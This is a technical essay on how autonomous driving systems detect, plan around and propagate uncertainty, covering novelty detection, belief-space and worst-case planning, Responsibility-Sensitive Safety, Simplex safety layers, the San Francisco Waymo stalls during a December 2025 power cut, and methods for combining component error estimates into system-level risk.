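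This makes benchmark results hard to interpret. Some developers train detectors on examples of novelty. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, learns from everyday objects pasted at random sizes and positions into street images. If one of those objects is a cow, a real cow on the road no longer tests whether the detector can notice something unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues warn that models can do well on known novelties and poorly on others. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) found that the detectors of its time approached random guessing as the test moved to realistic images. Newer detectors are better, and the networks in DriveOSS were trained without unusual objects. But people still chose the test objects, such as ladders and shopping carts, so even a good score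 would mainly be evidence about similar objects.

One approach is to use different kinds of sensor. Lidar works in the dark and can detect a solid object in the road without identifying it. In DriveOSS, however, adding cameras to lidar networks did not consistently improve detection of unknown objects. One combined network did worse than its lidar-only version under all five scoring methods. This is evidence against merging the sensors in one network, but it is less relevant to a separate backup such as Volvo's emergency braking.

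Another reply is to check whether the detector's outputs make physical sense. If a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels, an object *h* pixels tall at distance *D* has a real height of

*H* = *hD* / *f*.

With a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels, a "pedestrian" 75 pixels tall at 24 metres is 1.8 metres tall, which is plausible. One that is 150 pixels tall at that distance would be 3.6 metres tall, so the label, the box or the distance must be wrong. Other checks flag objects that vanish or change label. In the Tempe crash, the label for Elaine Herzberg changed for the third time about 3.8 seconds before impact, and about 2.6 seconds before the software computed a collision. An alarm after three changes would have come early enough to matter, although nobody knows how often such a rule would have raised false alarms on ordinary trips. Physical checks don't require a list of novel conditions,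 but they can't detect an error that is consistent and plausible, such as a person whom the detector never reports.

The car can also compare predicted outcomes with actual ones. If it predicts a deceleration of 7 m/s² and achieves only 4.5, the road is more slippery than predicted, whatever the cause. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor that predicts a range of costs for a planned path and raises an alarm if the actual cost falls outside it. They also recommend monitoring for changes over different periods, since warehouse lighting can fail suddenly, while the plants around a farm robot grow slowly. Outcome monitoring can respond to conditions that nobody listed in advance, but it often responds late, and some errors have no visible outcome. For example, if the car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, its records will look like those of an ordinary trip.

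## How should a system act when it is uncertain?

After a novelty alarm or a weak detection, the city car's planner still has to choose a speed and a path. If it braked whenever it was uncertain, false alarms alone would keep the car stopped, but treating the latest label as certain would repeat the mistake Uber's software made in Tempe.

### Slowing down to see more

Suppose the car approaches a parked van and can't see whether someone is standing behind it. Engineers can model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand* (2024) gives the standard treatment. The controller keeps a *belief* *b*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and its policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy maximises the expected total reward, which designers set to favour progress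 and penalise collisions. After an action *a* and an observation *z*, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*) Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*),

where *T* is the probability of moving from state *s* to *s*′, and *O* is the probability of observing *z* there.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is behind the van. The camera can see under the van, and the detector reports feet 60 per cent of the time if a person is there and 5 per cent of the time if not. If the detector reports feet, the probability that someone is there rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.045) = 57 per cent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 4.5 per cent.

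Planning over beliefs also gives the car a reason to slow down before it has more information. Suppose the space behind the van comes into view only when the car is 12 metres away. At 50 km/h the car needs 21 metres to stop, so it would detect the person too late, but at 30 km/h it needs only 9. A planner that ignores future observations has to choose immediately between driving on and stopping. A belief-space planner can slow the car to 30 km/h and decide once the space is visible, which adds about two seconds over 40 metres.

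Exact solutions require too much computation because a plan needs an action for every possible series of observations. With three actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan contains 31 decisions, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible plans. A car has far more options and must replan several times a second. Practical planners therefore approximate, for example by examining a sample of possible futures.

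Some planners deal with hidden traffic. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) describes one by Hubmann and colleagues that accounts for vehicles that may be hidden and for what the car will be able to see later. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies the same framework to a pedestrian who may or may not be present near an obstacle. Other planners steer the car off its path to get a better view. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects that expert human drivers usually keep to their path when their view is blocked.

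The system must also maintain its belief about a road user that disappears from view. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a scene in which an existing system, SparseDrive, loses track of a road user as soon as another vehicle hides it, then plans a path that crosses the road user's actual future path. The paper's system keeps a hypothesis about the hidden road user and leaves more room.

### The price of a margin

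Belief-space planning weighs collisions against delay, so a large enough saving of time can justify some risk. A *chance constraint* instead sets a limit that the plan may not exceed:

*P*(gap < required gap) ≤ *δ*.

Suppose the car must keep a gap of 10 metres, its distance estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, and the allowed risk *δ* is 0.001. A normal error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations in one direction with probability 0.001, so the estimated gap has to be at least

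10 + 3.09 × 1.5 = 14.6 metres.

This assumes that the engineers know the error distribution. If the true standard deviation is 3 metres, the margin of 4.6 metres is only 1.55 standard deviations, and the risk rises to about 6 per cent, roughly sixty times the allowed level. A mistake of this size is plausible, since Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the spread of an ensemble greatly understated its position errors.

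The required gap also depends on the shape of the error distribution. For unbiased errors of any shape, the probability of exceeding *k* standard deviations in one direction is at most 1/(1 + *k*²). Guaranteeing 0.001 by this bound requires a *k* of 31.6, which increases the gap to 57 metres. The 0.001 allowance also applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over 50 decisions could reach 5 per cent. Keeping the total below 0.001 in every case means allowing 0.00002 per decision, which requires a gap of 16.2 metres even with normal errors.

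### Forecasts that run out

Conformal prediction can replace the assumed distribution with measured errors. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to forecasts of vehicle positions over the next eight seconds. A network proposes several paths for each vehicle. Using recorded drives from the nuPlan dataset, the team measured the network's errors along and across the route and calibrated separately for four kinds of situation. Errors at successive moments are related, so the team used a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together, to build regions meant to contain the vehicle throughout the forecast.

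They also estimated how much of each forecast a planner could use. The usable part ends when a risk score of their own design passes 0.8, so its length depends on their judgement and is not covered by the statistical guarantee.

| Situation | Coverage, target 80% | Average area | Usable time | Coverage, target 95% | Average area | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 3.9 s | 99.0% | 529 m² | 0.3 s |
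| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 41 m² | 2.5 s | 96.5% | 390 m² | 0.0 s |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 1.1 s | 95.8% | 1,312 m² | 0.5 s |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 68 m² | 0.8 s | 93.7% | 657 m² | 0.1 s |

(The "roundabout" scenes are ones that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas.)

Coverage is close to the target or above it, with a small shortfall for lane changes, but the regions are large. At intersections, the 95 per cent region has the average area of a square 36 metres on a side, and a car that kept out of it could hardly enter the intersection. Shu and colleagues consider the 80 per cent level the best compromise, but at that level one forecast in five can leave its region. Even then, the usable forecast at an intersection lasts 1.1 seconds, while the city car takes about 2.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. A forecast also counts as correct if any of the proposed paths fits, so a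 planner would have to allow for all of them. The team has not yet connected the method to a planner.

### Everywhere a pedestrian could be

Engineers who can't justify a probability estimate can instead plan for everything that is physically possible. A *reachable set* contains every position that another road user could reach within a given time. A person who moves at no more than *v* metres per second will be within *vt* metres of her current position after *t* seconds. In the 2.5 seconds the car needs to stop, someone walking at 2 m/s can cover 5 metres and a child running at 5 m/s can cover 12.5. A car that had to allow for a running child anywhere within 12.5 metres of its path would have to drive very slowly on most city streets.

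This method needs bounds but no probabilities. If a cyclist rides out at 8 m/s, the set calculated for a running child is too small and the guarantee no longer applies. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) assumes that hidden vehicles have limited speed and acceleration and don't reverse. It uses *contingency planning* to avoid some of the excess caution. The planner builds a tree of trajectories whose first part leaves open both a normal continuation and a safe response to the worst case. The car commits to one branch when it can see more.

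Worst cases are also useful for testing. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* searches the legal paths a hidden vehicle could take for the one where the car's best possible response scores lowest.

### What other drivers may reasonably do

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the vehicles around it all steer into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying parked. They therefore propose planning for the worst *reasonable* behaviour of others, an idea from the legal duty of care, and call this approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

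RSS formalises five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum gap of

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² / 2*b*₂,

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at *v*₁ and may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. The front car travels at *v*₂ and brakes at *b*₂ at most.

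If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at *b*₁ or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that the rear car never hits the one in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and every dangerous period passes without a collision and ends with the gap safe again or the car stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified this rule and the corresponding one for cars approaching head-on.

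The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *b*₂. An unlimited *b*₂ would be safest, but the system would then have to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that nobody can ensure future safety without assumptions about other vehicles.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the effect of uncertain inputs. In their example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, and acceleration is up to 0.3 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²).

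| Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g or more | 1 g at most | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 g or more | 1 g at most | 52.4 m |
| 0.6 g or more | over 1 g | 72.4 m |
| 0.05 g or more (ice) | 1 g at most | 695.3 m |

A slope is enough to move a car from the first row to the second. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a car can brake at 0.6 g on the flat but at only about 0.5 g on a 10 per cent descent. The third row in effect assumes that the front car stops dead, as it might if it hit a fallen boulder. The car can't measure the other driver's brakes or tyres, and braking depends on the friction under each wheel during the stop, not the average for the road. Applying a single worst case to the whole operational design domain (ODD) would require gaps of more than half a kilometre on a dry summer day.

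Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 9 m/s² approaches one at 15 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s². They stop in 50 and 56 metres, so if the rear car responds instantly, the formula requires no gap between them. But the rear car gains 16 metres before their speeds match, so it hits the front car if it starts closer than that. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, which excludes this case. The 2019 paper adds a term to cover it.

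Koopman and colleagues handle uncertain conditions by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into small regions, such as "dry and flat" or "possible ice", and proving a safe gap for each. The car chooses a region from the available evidence, so it would switch to a more cautious one if it detected freezing temperatures near a bridge or a ball rolling into the street. This makes the proofs usable, but a proof for dry roads does not protect a car that has failed to recognise ice. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching to future work, and Salvi and colleagues later used fuzzy logic to smooth the transitions between such regions. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded Koopman and colleagues' study.

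### A simple layer that can overrule

RSS can check a learned planner's decisions, but it can't keep a safe distance from a pedestrian whom the car has not detected. *Run-time assurance* pairs the learned software with a simpler layer that engineers can verify and that can limit or replace its actions. Lui Sha introduced this design for control systems under the name Simplex. A later version, Perception Simplex, adds a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

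*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

The guarantee also determines a safe speed. With *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.2 metres (invented values), the layer is guaranteed to detect a 0.4-metre obstacle only within 10 metres. The city car can stop in that distance from 30 km/h but not from 50 km/h.

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it brakes for obstacles in neighbouring lanes because it has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this caution by letting the layers exchange information in both directions. When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned layer missed, it first sends the location and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes if it doesn't. This preserves the guarantee because every action must still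 pass the check.

In the other direction, the safety layer uses the learned layer's lane markings to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified outputs, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane detector is working and is independent of the learned obstacle detector. They rule out using any output that the obstacle detector depends on.

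They tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, with a learned driver they had made unable to detect a parked obstacle. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 |

The learned driver in CARLA could not accept constraints, so the team tested the request for a new plan separately in nuPlan's simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No single system has yet used both links. The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight on roads with no other traffic. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road.

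The independence condition is also harder to meet than it appears from the proof. The lane and obstacle detectors use the same sensor data, so low sun could make both fail. If both have failed, a lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.2, and a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, the paper's formulas give a risk of 0.92 for the learned driver alone. Perception Simplex lowers the risk to 0.20 if the lane fault doesn't affect the safety layer, but only to 0.56 if the fault misleads that layer half the time. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and place it outside their guarantee, but whether it is marginal depends on how often the two detectors fail together.

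### 829 cars in a power cut

An uncertain car can fall back in graded steps, from slowing down, the mildest, to braking to a stop, the strongest. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a new vehicle could stay below 20 km/h in many conditions until its developers have evidence to support higher speeds. At 20 km/h, the city car stops in 5 metres. If slowing down doesn't resolve the doubt, the car can ask a person. Vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, contact remote staff who advise them but don't take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

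On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

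Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

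City officials and news reports confirm the outline of Waymo's account but describe worse consequences. In *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing mentions two cars that emergency crews had to move, while the authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

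Each request was reasonable on its own. The trouble arose because hundreds of cars were uncertain about the same thing at the same time. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars normally makes 200 requests an hour and its staff can answer 300. If a power cut raises this to 800 requests an hour, the backlog grows by about 500 an hour. After 12 minutes, 100 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 20 minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has per vehicle. Sizing the team as if requests were independent is the same mistake as multiplying the miss rates of two sensors that the same traffic can block.

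Philip Koopman, the first author of the RSS study, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here, since Waymo had programmed the requests into the cars and says it designed them for its early deployment. Its main fix also changes how the cars behave. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark intersections without sending a request. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge. The fleet-wide message removes the queue but creates another shared dependency, because a wrong message would reach every car at once.

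### When stopping is the hazard

A stopped car can no longer run into anyone, but other people may run into it or need the space it occupies. This danger depends on where the car stops and lasts until it moves again. Suppose a car on a motorway loses its front camera but still has radar. If it stops in its lane, it will wait 20 minutes for recovery. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute that another vehicle hits it, the total risk is about 2 per cent. Driving 300 metres to the hard shoulder at 30 km/h would take 36 seconds. Even with a 0.5 per cent risk of a collision, that would be four times safer. If the car has lost every sensor, stopping at once is probably safer.

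Fallback planning has to include where the car can stop and how long it may have to stay there. A level crossing, a tunnel or the exit of a fire station is a bad place to stop, even at low speed. Several stopped cars can also trap one another, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

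To make this comparison, designers need to know how often cautious stops prevent collisions and how much harm the stops cause. The San Francisco records contain little data on either. The stop counts don't show which dark intersections would have been dangerous to cross without confirmation, and at the city's hearing Waymo would not say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

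## How does uncertainty pass from one layer to the next?

Suppose the city car's engineers want to know how often it will fail to stop for a pedestrian. Each layer uses a different kind of number. The operational design domain (ODD) lists ranges, such as rain from 0 to 2.5 mm per hour. A fault tree or Markov chain takes an error rate as input. The detector produces a score, such as 0.8, for one object in one image. The rainfall range doesn't show how often it rains or how rain affects the detector. Even a well-calibrated score is not a miss rate, because the detector gives no score to people it misses.

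### Averaging over conditions

The basic link between the layers is the *law of total probability*. If the conditions *c* don't overlap and cover every case, then

*P*(miss) = Σ *P*(miss | *c*) *P*(*c*).

The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions, tests measure the miss rate in each, and weather and traffic records show how often each occurs. The overall miss rate is the average of these miss rates, weighted by frequency. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 5 per cent in light rain therefore has an overall miss rate of 2.2 per cent in a city where it rains 30 per cent of the time.

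That figure assumed that pedestrians are equally common in both kinds of weather. The frequencies should be shares of the pedestrians the car meets, but weather records give shares of hours. If half as many people are out per hour when it rains, only 17.6 per cent of the pedestrians the car meets are in the rain, and the miss rate is 1.7 per cent.

Errors that occur together cause more trouble. For a camera and a radar, engineers can multiply the two miss rates within each condition and then average the products across conditions. With dense traffic listed as a condition, the calculated rate at which both sensors in the fault tree miss was 0.69 per cent, against 0.15 per cent without it. The calculation still assumes that the sensors fail independently within each condition. If wet snow on the front of the car covers both sensors, and nobody listed that condition, the result is again too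 low.

A detector error also has no fixed meaning for safety. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car can stop from 30 km/h, which takes 9 metres, but not from 50 km/h, which takes 21. The full calculation therefore needs another factor:

*P*(harm) = Σ Σ *P*(harm | *e*, *c*) *P*(*e* | *c*) *P*(*c*),

summed over the conditions *c* and the kinds of error *e*. The first factor depends on the planner and the brakes, the second on the detector and the third on the surroundings. Suppose the detector first reports a pedestrian at less than 21 metres in 4 per cent of encounters and at less than 9 metres in 0.5 per cent. With the same detector, the car is then unable to stop in time eight times as often at 50 km/h as at 30.

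### From a parking hazard to a confidence value

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to connect all the layers for a self-parking car. They first draw a graph of the car's abilities, such as detecting an obstacle, and link each one to the parts of the ODD that affect it. Then they take a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object, and list the events before and after it. Each event has its own operating conditions. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting, the sun's angle, the car's speed and the curves of the road, while braking depends on speed and the road surface. These conditions become ODD attributes with units and limits, such as 0.77 cm per hour for the start of heavy rain.

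A decision tree trained on simulated drives then refines the limits, but some of the results are implausible. Under the published rules, a car driving faster than about 57 km/h in rain above 1.84 cm per hour is inside its ODD if fog cuts visibility to 2,615 metres or less, but outside it if visibility is better. This is presumably an accident of the simulated data, and someone who understands the hazard would have to reject such a rule. The speed is also unusually high for a car park.

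The next step converts the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a probability table. Experts fill in the initial tables, and simulation data can update them. Further variables represent the training data, the testing and the detector's uncertainty, estimated from repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout. While the car drives, its sensors measure the current weather, lighting and speed, and the network computes a confidence value.

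An invented table shows how a calculation of this kind works. It gives the probability that the detector's output is correct.

| | Dropout runs agree | Dropout runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 90% |
| Rain | 95% | 70% |

If the dropout runs agree and the car is 80 per cent sure that it is raining, the probability is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 99 = 95.8 per cent. If they disagree, it is 74 per cent. Both results assume that the 80 per cent already includes any information the dropout runs give about the weather. The calculation combines the detector's own uncertainty with the operating conditions in one figure that a system model can use.

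The result depends on where the table's values come from. Dropout runs may disagree more often in rain, so experts who lower confidence once for rain and again for disagreement could count the same effect twice. Using measured error rates for each of the four cells would avoid this. The measure of training data has a similar weakness, because it divides the number of relevant scenes by the total number of samples. Adding 10,000 pictures of empty garages lowers it, even though the detector still has the same number of pictures of hidden pedestrians to learn from.

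Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the CARLA simulator, where a script changed the weather and the network computed a confidence value as the car drove. They report no collision counts and no comparison with a car that lacks the network. They also didn't check whether the detector was correct about 90 per cent of the time when the confidence was 0.9. The study shows that such a chain of models can run in a simulated car, but provides no evidence that it makes the car safer.

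### Error rates from a decision tree

*Uncertainty wrappers*, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE), also use current conditions to estimate how likely a learned component is to be wrong, but they base the estimate on measured errors. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, explain that a wrapper treats the component as a black box. A decision tree divides the operating conditions, such as rain and darkness, into areas with similar error rates. For each area, engineers count the errors on calibration data and compute an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. Experts can read the tree and check whether its divisions make sense. Because the boundaries between areas are sharp, a tiny change in the weather can make the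 estimate jump. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this problem.

A second model estimates the probability that the component is being used outside its intended scope, for instance when GPS shows that a car with a German traffic-sign classifier is in another country. The engineers assume that every out-of-scope answer is wrong. If the tree's limit on the error probability is 1 per cent and the chance of being out of scope is 2 per cent, the combined limit is 0.98 × 1 + 2 = 2.98 per cent.

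*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) groups wrappers with conformal prediction because both come with statistical guarantees. Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and returns a set of answers, whereas a wrapper keeps the model's single answer and returns an error rate, which a fault tree needs.

Groß and colleagues tested wrappers on a classifier for German traffic signs. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and other disturbances to series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign. In series of ten images, the classifier got 7.89 per cent of the images wrong. A majority vote over all ten images was wrong in 3.69 per cent of the series. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been wrong in less than 0.06 per cent, but they were not independent, because the same rain or dirt affects one image after another.

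Groß and colleagues also compared ways to combine the error estimates for individual images. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score due to error estimates that were too low.

| Combined estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
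| Product of all the estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| New tree that uses the whole series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the estimates assumes they are independent, and it produced by far the most overconfidence. It still had a better Brier score than the more cautious method of taking the highest estimate, so an engineer who compared only Brier scores would prefer the more dangerous method. The new tree did best on both measures. Its inputs include how many of the images agree with the vote and how certain the earlier answers were. In 65.9 per cent of cases, it limited the error probability to 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

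That confidence level is probably too high. All the calibration images came from 392 approaches to signs, each copied 28 times with different disturbances. The limits appear to have been calculated as if these images were independent. The team also left out the scope model because every test image was within scope, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrapper performs in conditions that nobody listed.

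### 22 people in the fog

An upper limit combines what engineers measured with how much data they had. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the two apart with *subjective logic*, which is related to the evidence theory that Adee used. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, and a base rate *a*, the probability assumed before there is any evidence. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

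*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2),

and the expected probability of success is *b* + *a* · *u*. With no data, *u* is 1 and the expected probability is just the base rate.

CUBICS divides the ODD into situations, such as "rainy night", and keeps a separate opinion for each. It then combines the opinions, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. Herd and colleagues tried it with a standard object detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They recorded whether the detector found each labelled person, and the share it found is called recall. The base rate is 0.5.

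| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.6531 | 0.3468 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.6499 | 0.3497 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.5782 | 0.4164 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.2083 | 0.7083 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 does not show how much lower recall was in fog at dawn or dusk, where the detector found only 5 of 22 people (23 per cent). Taking the base rate into account raises that estimate to 25 per cent. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be from 10 to 44 per cent, if the 22 people count as independent. Several may have been in the same picture, which would make the range wider.

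Even the top of the range is far below the pooled figure, so Herd and colleagues are too generous when they use this result as an example of recall that looks adequate but rests on scarce data. Their advice to restrict driving in such fog or collect more data there first is still sound.

The combined estimate has the same expected recall as the pooled one, 0.653, but about 21 times its uncertainty. By the formula for *u*, an estimate based on about 1,150 people, instead of 24,650, would be this uncertain. Herd and colleagues attribute the increase to situations with little data and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, and they call the pooled estimate potentially overconfident.

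These two causes can't explain much of the 21-fold increase. Only 0.09 per cent of the people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so raising recall for them from 10 to 44 per cent would change overall recall by 0.03 percentage points. Uncertainty about the frequencies adds little if they are estimated from the same data as the recalls. Suppose two situations have 1,000 people each and recalls of 0.8 and 0.5. The overall recall is 0.65 with a standard error of 1.07 percentage points, whether engineers pool the data or estimate each recall and frequency separately and then combine them. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from the rule that subjective logic uses to combine opinions.

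A separate recall figure for each situation is more useful than a pooled figure, particularly when a car moves to a new city, because the pooled figure can't be adjusted for the conditions there. If 5 per cent of the pedestrians in the new city appear in fog at dawn or dusk, expected recall falls from 65.3 to about 63.3 per cent, and the lack of fog data begins to matter.

The car also has to identify which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80 per cent to clear weather and 20 per cent to fog, CUBICS divides a miss between them, adding 0.8 of a failure to clear weather and 0.2 to fog. Small errors in this step can badly distort the results for a rare situation. Wrongly assigning 1 per cent of the clear daytime results to fog at dawn or dusk would raise expected recall there from 25 to 51 per cent. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases as such errors accumulate,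 but by their formula it would fall in this example from 0.083 to 0.030, even though the estimate would be wrong.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. CUBICS counts missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone right in front of the car. It gives old results full weight even if the detector's performance changes, and each added attribute multiplies the number of situations. It can't account for a situation that nobody defined. They tested it on a single component and left combining several to future work, so it does not yet carry uncertainty from the detector to the planner.

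### Judging a warning by its use

A planner can make good or bad use of the same uncertainty estimate. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that engineers should therefore judge a component's uncertainty measure by its effect on the whole system. They start with a requirement for the system, that the cost *C* of its action exceeds a limit *k* with probability below *α*, and expand it with the law of total probability:

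Σ Σ *P*(*C* > *k* | *l*, *z*) *P*(*l* | *z*) *P*(*z*) < *α*.

Here *z* is the kind of scene, and *l* describes how the component's stated uncertainty relates to its actual error. The engineers measure how the planner performs for each combination of *l* and *z*, and how often each kind of scene occurs. The requirement for the component is then that its distribution *P*(*l* | *z*) satisfies the inequality.

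Consider a simplified case with one kind of scene, where a planner fails 1 per cent of the time when the forecast is good and 20 per cent of the time when it is bad. Suppose the system is allowed to fail at most 3 per cent of the time. If *q* is the share of bad forecasts, then 0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* ≤ 0.03, so at most 10.5 per cent of forecasts can be bad. With a more careful planner that fails only 5 per cent of the time when the forecast is bad, up to half of the forecasts can be bad.

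Deglurkar and colleagues tested these ideas on a driving system using recorded scenes from nuScenes. A network forecasts where the nearest road user will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. They measured the forecast's uncertainty in two ways, by the spread of the most likely path and by how evenly the probability is divided among alternative paths. When uncertainty rises, one planner keeps further from the other road user and another gives more weight to staying in its lane. The costs below are in hundredths, relative to a planner that knows the true future, and lower is better. The safety cost measures how close the car comes to others, and the overall cost also includes progress, lane position and smoothness.

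| Uncertainty measure | Planner's reaction | Overall cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread of likeliest path | keep away | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spread of likeliest path | keep to lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Division among paths | keep away | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Division among paths | keep to lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Neither measure is better in general. For a planner that keeps away, the division among paths gives the best safety cost in the table but also the worst overall cost. Keeping to the lane improved overall driving but brought the car closer to others. However, the differences are small. If the distances are in metres, the worst planner came about 8 centimetres closer on average than one that knew the future. The risk of rare near-collisions, which matter most for safety, is also hard to judge from an average.

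The second test used a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A detector gives each object a confidence score, and a tracker uses a series of detections to determine whether the object exists. Poor detector calibration reduced the performance of a simple tracker that used each score unadjusted more than that of two others that used the average and variation of recent scores. A better tracker can therefore partly make up for a badly calibrated detector.

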